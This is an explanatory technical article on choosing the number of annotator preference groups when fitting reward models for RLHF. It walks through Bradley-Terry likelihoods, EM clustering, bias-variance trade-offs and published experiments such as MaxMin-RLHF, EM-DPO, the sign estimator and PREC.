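# Choosing the number of preference groups when learning reward models from annotators who disagree

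## Annotators, reward models and the number of groups

A reward model is a function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, with higher numbers for better responses. Developers fit reward models to judgements from human annotators and then train a language model to produce responses that score well, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators often want different things; some prefer short answers, for example, and others prefer thorough ones. One remedy is to sort the annotators into K preference groups and fit a separate reward model to each group. The developer then has to choose K without any labels showing which group each annotator belongs to.

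### Comparisons and the single reward model

A record in a preference dataset holds a prompt, two or more responses, the annotator's choice and, if the collector kept it, an identifier for the annotator. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many language models. The prompt asks who the South African president is. One model answers Jacob Zuma, and another answers Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change. The annotator prefers the second answer, and most people would probably agree. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) simulates annotators who disagree, with a majority that prefers responses with positive sentiment and a minority that prefers short ones.

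The usual link between choices and rewards is the Bradley-Terry model. If r(x, y) is the reward of response y to prompt x, the probability that an annotator picks y₁ over y₂ is

P(y₁ over y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1.39 (the natural logarithm of 4) gives 0.8, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) traces the formula to a model in which each annotator has a fixed utility for each response, adds a random error from a Gumbel distribution to each utility, and picks the response with the larger total. The difference between two such errors follows the logistic curve σ. Because the formula depends only on reward differences, comparisons never determine the absolute level of a reward, as Liu and colleagues point out.

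*PEBS* (2026) describes the standard practice as pooling all annotators' choices into one likelihood and fitting one reward function. The developer takes a pretrained language model, replaces its output layer with one that produces a single score, and adjusts the weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. This assumes that all annotators have the same reward function r. Chakraborty and colleagues show that when groups of annotators differ, the pooled choice probability is the mean of the groups' probabilities, weighted by population share, and that minimizing the usual loss moves the model toward that mean.

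Suppose 70% of annotators choose a concise response with probability 0.8 and the other 30% choose it with probability 0.2. The pooled probability is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.5. The gap is 1.39 for the majority and −1.39 for the minority, so the gap fitted to the pooled data matches neither group's.

### A mixture of K groups

A mixture model replaces the single shared reward with a small number of reward functions. Each annotator belongs to one of K hidden groups. Group k has its own reward function rₖ and a population share ηₖ, and the shares sum to one. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) treats annotators as random draws from a target population, so ηₖ is the chance that a newly drawn annotator belongs to group k.

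Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, describe how data arise in such a model. Each of n annotators gets a group once, at random. The annotator then makes m choices, all of them governed by that group's reward. The prompts that an annotator sees do not depend on the group. Write pₖ(i, j) for the Bradley-Terry probability, under rₖ, of the choice that annotator i actually made in comparison j. The likelihood of everything annotator i did is then

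Lᵢ = Σₖ ηₖ Πⱼ pₖ(i, j),

and fitting the model means maximizing the sum of log Lᵢ over annotators.

The product sits inside the sum because one person has one group, and this is where annotator identities matter. Without identifiers each comparison has to stand alone, with likelihood Σₖ ηₖ pₖ(i, j), and that is just the pooled average again. Take two equally large groups with opposite views, each choosing its favoured response with probability 0.8. Any single choice is a coin flip, since 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. Yet two choices by the same person fall on the same side with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, where two coin flips would do so half the time. A developer can see that excess agreement only by knowing which choices came from one person. (Whether it is enough to recover K is a harder question.)

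Some public datasets keep annotator identifiers. The Reddit TL;DR feedback data, in which workers compare summaries of Reddit posts, includes a worker ID with each comparison, so researchers studying preference groups have used it repeatedly. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses 5,373 training comparisons from each of the five most prolific workers. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha, 2026) reports 53 workers in the training split and 63 in the test split, with 40 in both.

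### Fitting the groups with EM

The developer knows neither the annotators' groups nor the rewards, but estimating either would be routine given the other. Expectation-maximization (EM) alternates between these two problems.

1. Choose K starting reward models that differ from one another, and set every share to 1/K.
2. For each annotator i and group k, compute the responsibility γᵢₖ = ηₖ Πⱼ pₖ(i, j) / Σₗ ηₗ Πⱼ pₗ(i, j). By Bayes' rule, this is the probability that annotator i belongs to group k, given the current rewards and shares.
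3. Refit each reward model on all the comparisons, with weight γᵢₖ on those of annotator i.
4. Set each share ηₖ to the mean of γᵢₖ over all annotators, and go back to step 2 until little changes.

*Learning Real-Life Approval Elections* (2026) proves that the share update in step 4 also maximizes the expected log-likelihood for mixtures of voters. Step 2 relies on the assumption about prompts. If one group saw different prompts from another, the prompts would be evidence of membership, and the formula would need an extra term for them.

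In a simple example of assigning an annotator to a group, two groups hold opposite views, and each chooses its favoured response with probability 0.8. An annotator judges five contested pairs and sides with group A on four of them. Under A's reward these choices have probability 0.8⁴ × 0.2, and under B's reward 0.2⁴ × 0.8. Each choice on A's side multiplies the odds for A by 4, and the one choice on B's side divides them by 4, so together the five choices multiply the odds by 4³ = 64. If the groups are equally large, the odds are 64 to 1 and A's responsibility for the annotator is 64/65, or 0.985. If A makes up only a tenth of the population, the odds start at 1 to 9 and end near 7 to 1.

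| Choices on A's side, out of five | Odds for A, equal groups | Responsibility of A, equal groups | Responsibility of A when A is 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 1,024 to 1 | 0.999 | 0.991 |
| 4 | 64 to 1 | 0.985 | 0.877 |
| 3 | 4 to 1 | 0.800 | 0.308 |
| 2 | 1 to 4 | 0.200 | 0.027 |
| 1 | 1 to 64 | 0.015 | 0.002 |
| 0 | 1 to 1,024 | 0.001 | 0.000 |

As an example of the refit, suppose four annotators side with A on five, four, three and one of their five pairs, and the groups start with equal shares. A's new share is the average of the annotators' responsibilities for A, 0.70. If all the contested pairs have the same reward gap, A's new probability of choosing its favoured response is the weighted fraction of choices on A's side, 0.81. The probability that B's members choose A's side rises from 0.2 to 0.27, because the annotator who sided with A three times still counts one fifth toward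 B. The next round starts from these updated shares and probabilities.

### Hard and soft assignment

The procedure above is soft, meaning that an annotator can count partly toward several groups. Chakraborty and colleagues use a hard version in MaxMin-RLHF (named for a later step, which trains the language model for the worst-off group). Their algorithm assigns each annotator entirely to the group whose reward model gives the highest product of probabilities to that annotator's choices, then refits each reward model on the choices of its group's members. It takes K as given and has no population shares.

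Park and colleagues state the corresponding objective, which is to choose K reward functions that maximize

Σᵢ maxₖ Σⱼ log pₖ(i, j).

Their practical algorithm, ClusterDPO, uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the language model without a separate reward model. In DPO, the reward of a response is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the adjusted model to its probability under the original model, plus a term that cancels when responses are compared. ClusterDPO first picks K annotators at random and fits one model to each. In each later round, it draws K annotators at random, assigns each to the model that best explains their choices, and takes a few optimization steps on their data. It assigns all the annotators to models only after the last round.

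EM-DPO, by Chidambaram and colleagues, also adjusts language models directly but keeps the responsibilities and the shares. It returns K models and each annotator's weights. In the October 2025 revision of their paper, they argue that EM proper has better theoretical guarantees than the hard clustering used by the other two methods.

The MaxMin-RLHF assignment rule can distort the estimates for a small group. Take 1,000 annotators, 100 in group A and 900 in group B, with five contested comparisons each, and suppose the algorithm already has the correct reward functions for both groups. The rule assigns everyone with three or more choices on A's side to A, which on average includes 94 members of A and 52 of B. More than a third of the data for A's next refit therefore comes from members of B. The refit lowers A's estimated probability of choosing its favoured response from 0.8 to about 0.75,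 and further rounds leave it there, however many annotators the developer recruits in the same proportions. The rule also overestimates A's size by nearly half. Soft assignment with the correct group shares gives an annotator with three choices on A's side a weight of only 0.31 in A, and with enough annotators the correct estimates stay the same from round to round.

The difference between hard and soft assignment shrinks as each annotator makes more comparisons. A member of A who makes twenty choices typically sides with A on sixteen, which puts the odds of membership in A at 4¹², or about 17 million to 1, before accounting for the groups' shares. With thousands of comparisons per worker, as in the data of Park and colleagues, the two methods should give nearly the same assignments unless two groups' reward models make almost the same predictions. Hard assignment also takes less computation,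 since each annotator's data trains one model per round instead of all K.

The published evidence that the hard version works comes from a favorable setting. Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate 60 annotators, 30 in each of two groups with contrasting instructions, and fitted two reward models. After the fourth round, every annotator was in the correct group, and the result held on three such datasets. The groups were equal in size and designed to differ, and the algorithm was given the number of groups in advance.

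### Starting values, local optima and empty groups

With exact refits, a round of EM never lowers the likelihood, but EM can still stop at a local maximum that is not the best one. Suppose there are three types of annotator and K is 3. Two of the starting models may split the first type between them, leaving the third model to fit a compromise between the other two types. If each annotator is already assigned to the model that best predicts their choices, hard EM stops, even though there is a much better division that moving one annotator at a time does not reach.

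Starting from identical models is worse. The pseudocode for EM-DPO takes K copies of the same fine-tuned language model as input. Exact copies would all assign the same probability to any given choice, so every responsibility would be 1/K, all the models would refit on identically weighted data, and they would stay identical apart from randomness in training. EM therefore needs some initial difference between the groups. Chidambaram and colleagues write that they start from the assignments of K-means, a simple algorithm that groups points around K centres. They also warn that EM is sensitive to its starting values and may settle at a saddle point, where the likelihood is flat but not at a peak. They suggest annotators' demographics, or a language model acting as judge, as other sources of starting guesses. *The Sign Estimator* (2025), which includes a hard-assignment EM for preference data,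 lists both K and the starting strategy among the algorithm's inputs.

A group can also lose all its members. Under hard assignment, a reward model that isn't the best fit for any annotator has no data to refit on. It stays unchanged and empty unless the other models come to fit some annotators worse than it does. A milder form of this can happen in any round of ClusterDPO, because a model gets no update when it isn't the best fit for any of the K sampled annotators. Soft assignment seldom empties a group, but when a group's share falls, its responsibilities fall too, which lowers the share further. Either way, a developer who asked for five groups may end up with four. This may mean that four groups were enough, or only that the fifth model was poorly initialized.

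The common defence is to run EM several times and keep the run with the highest likelihood. *MMM* (2025), a method for clustering repeated measurements, does this with five random starts and notes that harder problems may need more. Its alternative is k-means++, which spreads the initial centres apart. How much restarts matter varies a lot. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) uses EM to estimate how reliable several language models are without knowing the right answers. In one setting, 247 of 250 runs from assorted starts reached the same solution, and the other three reached a degenerate one with a far lower likelihood, so keeping the best run was safe. In another setting, a degenerate solution that gave the strongest models very low reliability had the higher likelihood on every split of the data, so keeping the run with the highest likelihood would have picked the wrong answer.

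A developer who compares a two-group fit with a three-group fit is comparing two runs of an imperfect search, so a bad start for the three-group model can make two groups look sufficient. Each candidate K therefore needs its own set of restarts, which take a long time with large models. Chidambaram and colleagues report about 15 minutes for one DPO run on eight H100 processors, and they use five rounds of EM. If each refit of one group's model takes one such run, trying every K from 2 to 6 takes 25 hours with one start per K and 125 hours with five.

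### Three meanings of the right K

Even with a perfect search, the developer must still decide what "the right K" means. It can mean the number of types that generated the data, the number of groups whose models best predict new choices, or the number of models the developer has the resources to check and run. The fitted likelihood cannot settle the question, because an extra group can always copy an existing one, so the best attainable likelihood never falls as K grows.

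The number of generating types is well defined in a simulation. Chidambaram and colleagues simulated annotators from three personalities in one dataset and from the opinion polls of four countries in another, so the first has three types and the second has four, if each country counts as a type. There may be no such number for real people. Chidambaram and colleagues concede that preferences most likely lie on a continuous spectrum, but they defend discrete types as a standard approximation in psychometrics and economics that is easier to interpret and to fit with limited data.

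The K that predicts best can differ from the number of types even when types exist. Chidambaram and colleagues tuned K on validation data and chose four for both datasets, which matches the four countries in one but is one more than the three personalities in the other. They based the choice on the margin by which the fitted models favoured the chosen responses; accuracy showed no trend with K. The best-predicting K also depends on the amount of data. Merging two similar types may improve predictions when each has ten annotators but worsen them when each has a thousand.

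So far, results from real annotators offer only weak evidence that grouping improves prediction. Park and colleagues fitted two groups to their five Reddit workers and found that the grouped reward models, built on the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA 3, identified the workers' preferred summaries significantly more often than a single model did (p < 0.006). Shashidhar and colleagues split 21 workers into two groups. Their pooled model identified the preferred summary in 52.1% of test comparisons and the two group models in 53.2% and 52.7%, where guessing gives 50%. Their assignment step only chooses among K groups that the experimenter has already set up, although they describe the procedure as finding the optimal number of clusters. Neither experiment compared two groups with three, so neither is evidence that two is the right number.

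In the last meaning, the number of groups is how many models a developer can practically train and test. Park and colleagues use clustering because fine-tuning a language model for every individual may be impractical, and K models can be far fewer than the number of users. For EM-DPO, memory grows in proportion to K, and computation grows at least that fast because more groups may also need more rounds to converge. Every deployed model also needs its own testing, so a developer with only enough staff to evaluate three models has a good reason to stop at three, even if seven would predict better.

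Sometimes the K in the algorithm is only an intermediate step towards another result. *Near-Purity Screening and Dominant-Atom Estimation in Softmax Mixtures and Their Ensembles* (2026) describes an analysis of music listening that fits a mixture with five components, deliberately more than necessary, and then sorts the users with the clearest tastes into three clusters: indie and folk, electronic and dance, and pop and R&B. The three clusters stayed broadly the same when the mixture was refitted with four, six, seven or eight components. The EM procedure in *The Sign Estimator* averages the groups' utilities to improve its estimate of the population's mean utility, so nobody needs to interpret the groups. Liu and colleagues raise a prior question for the whole field, which is whether to estimate an average utility, a subgroup's utility, an individual's utility or a robust aggregate.

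Methods for choosing K differ in the same way. Some penalties on model size are meant to recover the number of types that generated the data, assuming there is such a number. Tests on held-out choices are used to find the K at which the model predicts best. With a similarity threshold, K depends on how much disagreement the developer will tolerate within a group, which is closer to a decision about cost and oversight. Two of these methods can therefore give different values of K on the same data without either being wrong.

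## How too few or too many groups distort the reward model

A developer can set the number of groups, K, anywhere from one, which gives everybody the same reward model, to the number of annotators, which gives each person their own. Shashidhar and colleagues describe clustering as a trade-off between these extremes. If K is too small, people who want different things share a model that matches none of them. If K is too large, each model is trained on so few choices that chance largely determines what it rewards.

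### Merging error and estimation error

Suppose half of the annotators choose response X over a fixed alternative 70% of the time, and the other half choose it 50% of the time. A developer knows which half each annotator belongs to, collects n comparisons from each half and wants to estimate both rates.

With K = 2, each group's estimate uses n comparisons. It is right on average, but chance gives it an expected squared error, called variance, of p(1 − p)/n. This is 0.21/n for one group and 0.25/n for the other, or 0.23/n on average. With K = 1, a single estimate uses all 2n comparisons, which halves the variance to 0.115/n. But that estimate centres on 0.6, which is 0.1 away from both true rates. This adds a squared bias of 0.1² = 0.01, which, unlike the variance, doesn't shrink as the developer collects more data.

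Separate estimates are better when 0.23/n is less than 0.01 + 0.115/n, which means above about 12 comparisons per group. If the rates are 0.65 and 0.55, the squared bias is only 0.0025 and the threshold rises to about 48. The general condition is

n > [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

so halving the gap between two groups roughly quadruples the data needed to justify separating them. The table gives the expected squared error in each case.

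| Comparisons per group | Rates 0.7 and 0.5, separate | Rates 0.7 and 0.5, pooled | Rates 0.65 and 0.55, separate | Rates 0.65 and 0.55, pooled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.0460 | 0.0330 | 0.0475 | 0.0263 |
| 12 | 0.0192 | 0.0196 | 0.0198 | 0.0124 |
| 50 | 0.0046 | 0.0123 | 0.0048 | 0.0049 |
| 200 | 0.0012 | 0.0106 | 0.0012 | 0.0031 |

If the reward is a weighted sum of d features, the model must estimate d weights, and its estimation error is roughly proportional to d divided by the number of comparisons in the group. Dividing N comparisons equally among K groups therefore makes the error in each group roughly proportional to Kd/N. The error from merging annotators of different types falls as K approaches the number of types, then stops falling. Randomly splitting in half a group whose members share the same preferences doubles their estimation error without reducing bias.

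The developer has to guess which group each annotator belongs to, and wrong guesses raise both thresholds. Suppose 30% of each estimated group belongs to the other group, and the mistakes are independent of the annotators' choices. The estimates for the 0.7 and 0.5 groups then centre on 0.64 and 0.56. The threshold rises from 12 to 18 comparisons per group, and from 48 to 75 for the closer pair of rates. If half of the assignments are wrong, no amount of data makes separate estimates worthwhile.

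Squared error gives squared bias and variance equal weight, but a developer may care more about bias because it pushes the same people's estimates in the same direction every time. *Offline Clustering of Preference Learning with Active-data Augmentation* (2025) describes a method that pools each user's data with data from similar users. A wider pool lowers noise but raises bias. The paper recommends narrow pools when annotators come from diverse regions, or when even a small bias between groups would do harm, as in healthcare and education. Wide pools suit users who are fairly alike and have each given little data.

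### Strong preferences in a pooled model

With K = 1, the pooled model can fail to represent even the average annotator. *The Sign Estimator*, by Ali Aouad, Aymane El Gadarri and Vivek Farias, shows that such a model can get the direction of the average preference wrong.

In one example, a share α of annotators gives response X a reward of 1, the rest give it −M, and everyone gives the alternative 0. The mean reward of X is α − (1 − α)M, but the pooled model depends only on how often annotators choose X, which is ασ(1) + (1 − α)σ(−M).

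With α = 0.8 and M = 9, the mean reward of X is 0.8 − 1.8 = −1, so the alternative is better on average. But annotators choose X in 0.8 × 0.731 + 0.2 × 0.0001 = 58.5% of comparisons, so the pooled model gives X a reward of +0.34. Stronger dislike among the minority hardly changes this share because σ flattens out, and a minority annotator with M = 4 already rejects X 98% of the time. Raising M from 4 to 9 lowers the mean reward from 0 to −1 but only moves the share of choices for X from 58.8% to 58.5%. The paper shows that the pooled reward has the wrong sign whenever α lies between 0.7 and 1 − 1/M, which is possible once M exceeds about 3.3.

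No method of fitting the pooled comparisons solves this in general. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove that with just two annotators and two responses, any algorithm that uses only pooled comparisons can miss the mean reward by an arbitrarily large amount, even with unlimited data. Suppose the two annotators together choose X over Y 60% of the time. If each chooses X 60% of the time, the mean reward gap is 0.41. If one chooses X 99.9% of the time and the other 20.1%, the pooled data are the same, but the mean gap is 2.76.

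The average reward across users is a natural target for a model that has to serve everyone, but standard methods such as DPO do not maximize it. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that a single reward for several types of user gives a well-defined training problem only if it is a weighted sum of the types' rewards, up to a constant.

Using two groups would help in principle, because the developer could average the correct groups' rewards of 1 and −9. But the −9 is hard to estimate. A member of the minority chooses X about once in 8,100 comparisons, so the developer could not distinguish a reward of −9 from one of −7 with a few hundred comparisons of this pair.

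### Estimating the average without groups

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias propose estimating the direction of the mean reward without groups or annotator identifiers. Their main assumption is symmetry: any departure from the mean reward is as common as the opposite departure. Under symmetry, annotators choose the response with the higher mean reward more than half the time. The sign estimator therefore picks the reward function that agrees with annotators' choices on as many pairs as possible. The usual loss also fits the exact choice probabilities, which causes the distortion. Farias (2026), in *Preference Modeling for LLM Alignment under Heterogeneity*, describes the method as a repurposing of economist Charles Manski's maximum score estimator.

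The sign estimator recovers the ranking of responses by mean reward but not the size of the gaps. Its error shrinks with the cube root of the number of comparisons, which is slower than the square-root rate of many standard estimators. It also assumes that preferences are symmetric around the average. The example above violates this assumption, since 80% of annotators have a mild preference and 20% have a strong one. Annotators there choose X 58.5% of the time, so the sign estimator would also rank X above the alternative, even though the alternative has the higher mean reward.

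### Small groups and a K that is slightly too small

If there are three types and K is 2, two of the types have to share a model. Which two depends on their sizes as well as their differences. Merging groups with population shares η₁ and η₂ and choice rates p₁ and p₂ adds

η₁η₂ / (η₁ + η₂) × (p₁ − p₂)²

to the population's mean squared error. Suppose three groups choose X 80%, 50% and 10% of the time, and make up 45%, 45% and 10% of the population. Merging the two large groups adds 0.020. Merging the small group with the 50% group adds only 0.013, even though those two differ by 40 points and the two large groups differ by 30. The best two-group fit therefore merges the small group, and the likelihood is highest for the same merger. The shared estimate is 0.43, which is off by 0.07 for the larger group and by 0.33 for the smaller one. An average over all annotators would make this model look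 quite accurate.

*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju et al., 2026) measured accuracy by group in a simulation with 60 scripted raters. The raters were split into three groups of 20, which favoured concise, detailed and technical answers respectively, and they followed their group's preference 80% to 85% of the time. They made 971 comparisons on 20 prompts. A single pooled model agreed with 46.9% of the test judgements, while three separate models agreed with 67.9%. The pooled model's accuracy was 56.2% for one group and about 41% for each of the others. With three models, accuracy ranged from 63.5% to 73.1% across the groups.

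The direction of this result is expected, but the size of the gain is doubtful because the pooled model was an easy baseline. It scored below the 50% that guessing would give. Gopinadh and colleagues also call the best-served group the majority, but each of the three groups had 20 raters, so group size can explain little of the imbalance. They chose K = 3 based on how compact the clusters were and report no accuracy for other values of K, so the experiment shows that one model was too few, but not that three was best.

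### Groups that chance creates

Extra groups do more damage when the developer doesn't know which group each annotator belongs to, unlike in the first example. An algorithm that groups annotators by their choices and then fits reward models to those same choices can create a difference between groups where none exists.

Suppose each annotator makes five comparisons between a concise and a detailed response, and all annotators are indifferent between the two, so each choice is a coin flip. EM with hard assignment and K = 2 can put everyone who picked the concise response three or more times into one group and everyone else into the other. The first group then chose the concise response in 69% of its comparisons, and the second in 31%. The refitted models reproduce these rates, nobody changes group, and the algorithm stops. Recruiting more annotators does not help, because the new ones split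 the same way.

The true rate is 50% for everybody, so the squared error is about 0.19² = 0.035, more than three times the error from merging the groups with rates of 0.7 and 0.5. With 50 comparisons per annotator, the two groups would have rates of about 56% and 44%, and the squared error would fall to about 0.003. Soft assignment also reduces the error. Given enough annotators, the best-fitting soft model makes the two groups identical, because one person's choices agree with each other no more often than coin flips would.

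### A test where two groups did better than three or five

*The Sign Estimator* includes one of the few direct comparisons of different values of K for reward models. The researchers selected 200 simulated personas from about 2,500 "digital twins", each of which reproduces a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. They gave GPT-4o-mini a summary of each persona and had it estimate the probability that this person would prefer one of two answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data. They then fitted a linear reward with 2,880 coefficients to each persona and treated these rewards as the truth.

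For the training data, they drew 4,000 users from the 200 personas, with repeats, and simulated five comparisons for each user. Because they knew every persona's reward, they could compare an estimate with the true mean reward by measuring the angle between the two coefficient vectors and the share of pairs that the two rewards rank differently.

They ran the hard EM algorithm of Chakraborty and colleagues with K = 2, 3 and 5, and averaged the resulting group rewards to estimate the population mean. K = 2 did better than the pooled model, but K = 3 and K = 5 did worse than K = 2. The sign estimator did best, although it ignores which user made which choice. In a separate test with 200,000 training comparisons, the sign estimator reduced the angle from about 63° to 41°, and it disagreed with the true mean on about 8% of pairs, compared with 12% to 13% for the pooled model. When they multiplied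 the variance of the personas' preferences by 12, disagreement rose to 18.2% for the pooled model and 11.2% for the sign estimator.

The researchers offer two possible reasons why K = 3 and K = 5 did worse. Dividing the users leaves less data for each group, and EM may converge to a bad solution. Their experiment does not separate these explanations, but both are plausible. With five comparisons from each of 4,000 users, a pooled model has 20,000 comparisons, or about seven per coefficient, while each of five equal groups would have about 1.4. The researchers started EM from random points around the pooled estimate and averaged all results over 20 runs, so any bad solutions lowered the reported performance. Restarting EM several times for each K and keeping the best run might have narrowed the gap.

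Five comparisons are also too few to assign most annotators to the right group. Two randomly chosen personas differed by 10 percentage points on average in how likely they were to choose a given answer. Suppose two equally large groups differ by that much on every pair of answers, with the first group choosing one answer 55% of the time and the second choosing it 45% of the time. Even an annotator who chooses the answer the first group favors in all five comparisons has only a 73% chance of belonging to that group. Assigning annotators by the majority of their five choices would be right 59% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip.

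The paper's text averages the groups' rewards weighted by the number of members in each group, but its pseudocode weights every group equally. With equal weights, a tiny spurious group would count as much as a large one, which would probably do the most harm at larger values of K.

The test measures how well each method estimates the population mean, so it is weak evidence of how well a group's model serves that group's members. In the coin-flip example, the false rates of 69% and 31% average to the correct 50%, but a developer who deployed the two models separately would give everyone an inaccurate model. The conference version of the paper adds tests on real human feedback, in which the sign estimator predicted preferences more accurately than the standard method and several methods that model user groups.

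### PREC: pooling labels among similar users

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* that three and five groups worked consistently well. Their method, PREC (Preference-based Reward Clustering), learns from people who label short clips of a robot's movement as good or bad. They tested it on four simulated walking and running robots, with 30 scripted users who each gave different weights to three features. For two of the robots, the features were energy efficiency, stable posture and a regular gait. A user labelled a clip good if its weighted score was above 0.5.

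PREC splits the reward model into an encoder and K small reward networks, one for each group. The encoder is a network that turns the robot's state and action at each moment into 128 numbers. Kim and colleagues train it on all users' clips, without labels, to predict how the robot's state will change next. They then freeze the encoder and fit the reward networks on top of it, so only these small networks have to learn from the scarce labels. A clip's predicted reward is the average over its time steps, and σ turns it into the probability that a member of the group labels the clip good.

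With hard EM, a group of two or three members would train its network on very few labels, so Kim and colleagues use a variant they call leaky EM. Each user still belongs to one group, where their labels have a weight of 1, but those labels also have a small weight ν in every other group (0.05 in the experiments).

With 30 users, this small leak affects small groups much more than large ones. In a group of 15, the 15 outsiders contribute 15 × 0.05 = 0.75 against the members' 15, or 5% of the total weight. In a group of three, outsiders contribute 31%, and in a group of one, 59%. A group with no members trains on everybody's labels equally and becomes a pooled model, so it can attract members again. But the leak also pulls a real minority of one or two people towards the majority.

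Kim and colleagues prove that if the assumed group shares stay fixed, leaky EM never lowers a lower bound on the log-likelihood from one round to the next. It can still end at a poor local solution, as ordinary EM can, and it can also lower the likelihood itself while raising the bound.

To check the groups, Kim and colleagues gave each user 50 labels and computed silhouette scores, which measure how much closer each user is to their own group than to the nearest other group. The maximum is 1, and a negative score means that users are typically closer to another group. They computed the scores from the users' true weights, which no developer would have for real people.

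| Grouping method | K = 2 | K = 3 | K = 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PREC | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Estimate each user's feature weights, then run K-means | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| Run K-means on the clips each user liked and disliked | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| Fit a network to each user, then group similar scores | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Random groups | 0.03 | −0.08 | −0.22 |

At K = 2, PREC scores only slightly higher than a method that estimates each user's weights separately, but at K = 5 it scores twice as high as that method. The other method had access to the three true features, and PREC did not. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to pooling. They say the other methods have to estimate each person's preferences from 50 labels before grouping anyone, while PREC refines the groups and their rewards together. PREC's own score still falls as K grows, mostly because it drops from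 0.63 to 0.37 on one robot, Walker2d.

### Welfare, noise and the number of labels

Kim and colleagues then trained one control policy for each group and scored the robot's movement by each user's own weights. They report the mean score over all users, the mean among the worst-off 30%, and the geometric mean, which is lower when scores are unequal. For this test, each user gave 50 labels on two of the robots and 100 on the other two. PREC with three or five groups scored higher than the pooled model, the 30 individual models and three other published methods on all four robots and all three measures. With two groups, PREC usually scored near the top.

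The pattern mostly held when the researchers corrupted 16% or 28% of the labels, for instance by flipping some and deleting others. They applied the same mix of errors to every user, so the test shows that pooling averages out general noise, but not how PREC handles a few careless users among many careful ones.

Further tests show how much the shared encoder and the leak each contribute. With both, the mean score on the Hopper robot was 0.766. Setting the leak to zero lowered it to 0.747, and replacing the encoder with an ordinary network lowered it to 0.643. The encoder affected the mean score more than the leak did on all four robots. The leak mattered more for the worst-off users of Walker2d, whose score rose from 0.364 to 0.481 when the researchers added it.

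Without the encoder, though, the leak was less reliable. It raised the score of the worst-off users on Walker2d from 0.188 to 0.425 but lowered it on Hopper from 0.564 to 0.510. All these figures are averages over K = 2, 3 and 5, so we can't tell from them whether the leak helps more when there are more groups, as one would expect from its design.

The most useful result for choosing K comes from Hopper, where Kim and colleagues varied the number of labels per user. With 10 to 50 labels per user, PREC did substantially better overall than both the pooled model and the individual models. The individual models improved steadily with more data, and at 500 labels per user they had the highest mean and geometric mean scores. This matches the squared-error calculation, in which more data reduces estimation error and makes finer divisions worthwhile, until each person can have their own model.

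One finding fits the calculation less well. With few labels, the pooled policy had the best or nearly the best score among the worst-off 30%, but its score fell sharply as the number of labels rose from 100 to 500. Kim and colleagues attribute this to increasingly diverse and conflicting preferences, but a constant bias should make the pooled model's performance level off rather than decline. Perhaps a vague reward learned from a few labels produces ordinary movement that nobody minds much, while a more precise one pushes the robot towards what most users want.

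### Why the two experiments disagree about larger K

The number of judgements per person is probably the main reason. PREC had 50 or 100 labels from each user, while the EM test in *The Sign Estimator* had five comparisons from each. In the earlier example, where two groups choose the same side 55% and 45% of the time, 50 comparisons per person would assign about 76% of annotators to the right group, compared with 59% for five. PREC's scripted users also disagreed in simpler ways. Their tastes varied along three features, and without added noise each user always gave the same clip the same label. The personas' choices in the EM test were random draws from probabilities that often differed only slightly.

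PREC's groups also share more than the groups in the EM test did. They all use the same encoder, and the leak lets each reward network learn a little from everyone. In the EM test, the groups shared input features taken from an existing language model, but each group had to estimate all 2,880 coefficients from its own members' choices, so adding a group had a bigger downside than it does in PREC.

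The two experiments also measured different things. Kim and colleagues measured whether each user got a robot that suited them, which more groups can directly improve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias measured how close the average of the group rewards came to the population's mean reward. More groups bring that average closer only if they reduce the distortion of strong preferences by more than they increase estimation error. With the same data, K = 5 could do well on the first measure and badly on the second.

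Neither experiment establishes what K should be for a language model with real annotators. A team that collects five comparisons per person is in a similar position to the persona test and has good reason to be wary of K above 2. Larger values are more promising with 50 or more comparisons per person and a shared representation, although the evidence for them comes from 30 scripted users and simulated robots.

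### Letting the cost of validation set K

Kim and colleagues leave the choice of K to whoever deploys the robots rather than trying to discover it, arguing that each extra group means another policy to validate. Their example is a powered exoskeleton that supports a person's legs. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats exoskeletons for medical use as prescription devices that need software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation. A company can choose a small K where the rules are strict and a larger K, with finer distinctions, where they are looser. They make this argument even for users with 500 labels each, for whom individual models did better on most measures. *Toward Deployable Pluralistic Alignment in Robotics*, the conference version of the work, also argues for a limited number of policies.

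The cost of validation is a better guide to the maximum K than to K itself. A company that can afford to validate five policies may not need five. PREC did consistently well with both three and five groups, so the company should look for a worthwhile gain from five groups before paying to validate two more policies. A low limit also has a drawback, which may affect very few people. In the example with three groups and K = 2, the company saves the price of one validation, but the smallest group, a tenth of the population, gets a model that is off by 33 percentage points. Neither the validation budget nor the average error would reveal this, so the company would have to measure the error for each group, including groups it has decided to merge.

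## What comparisons can reveal about the number of groups

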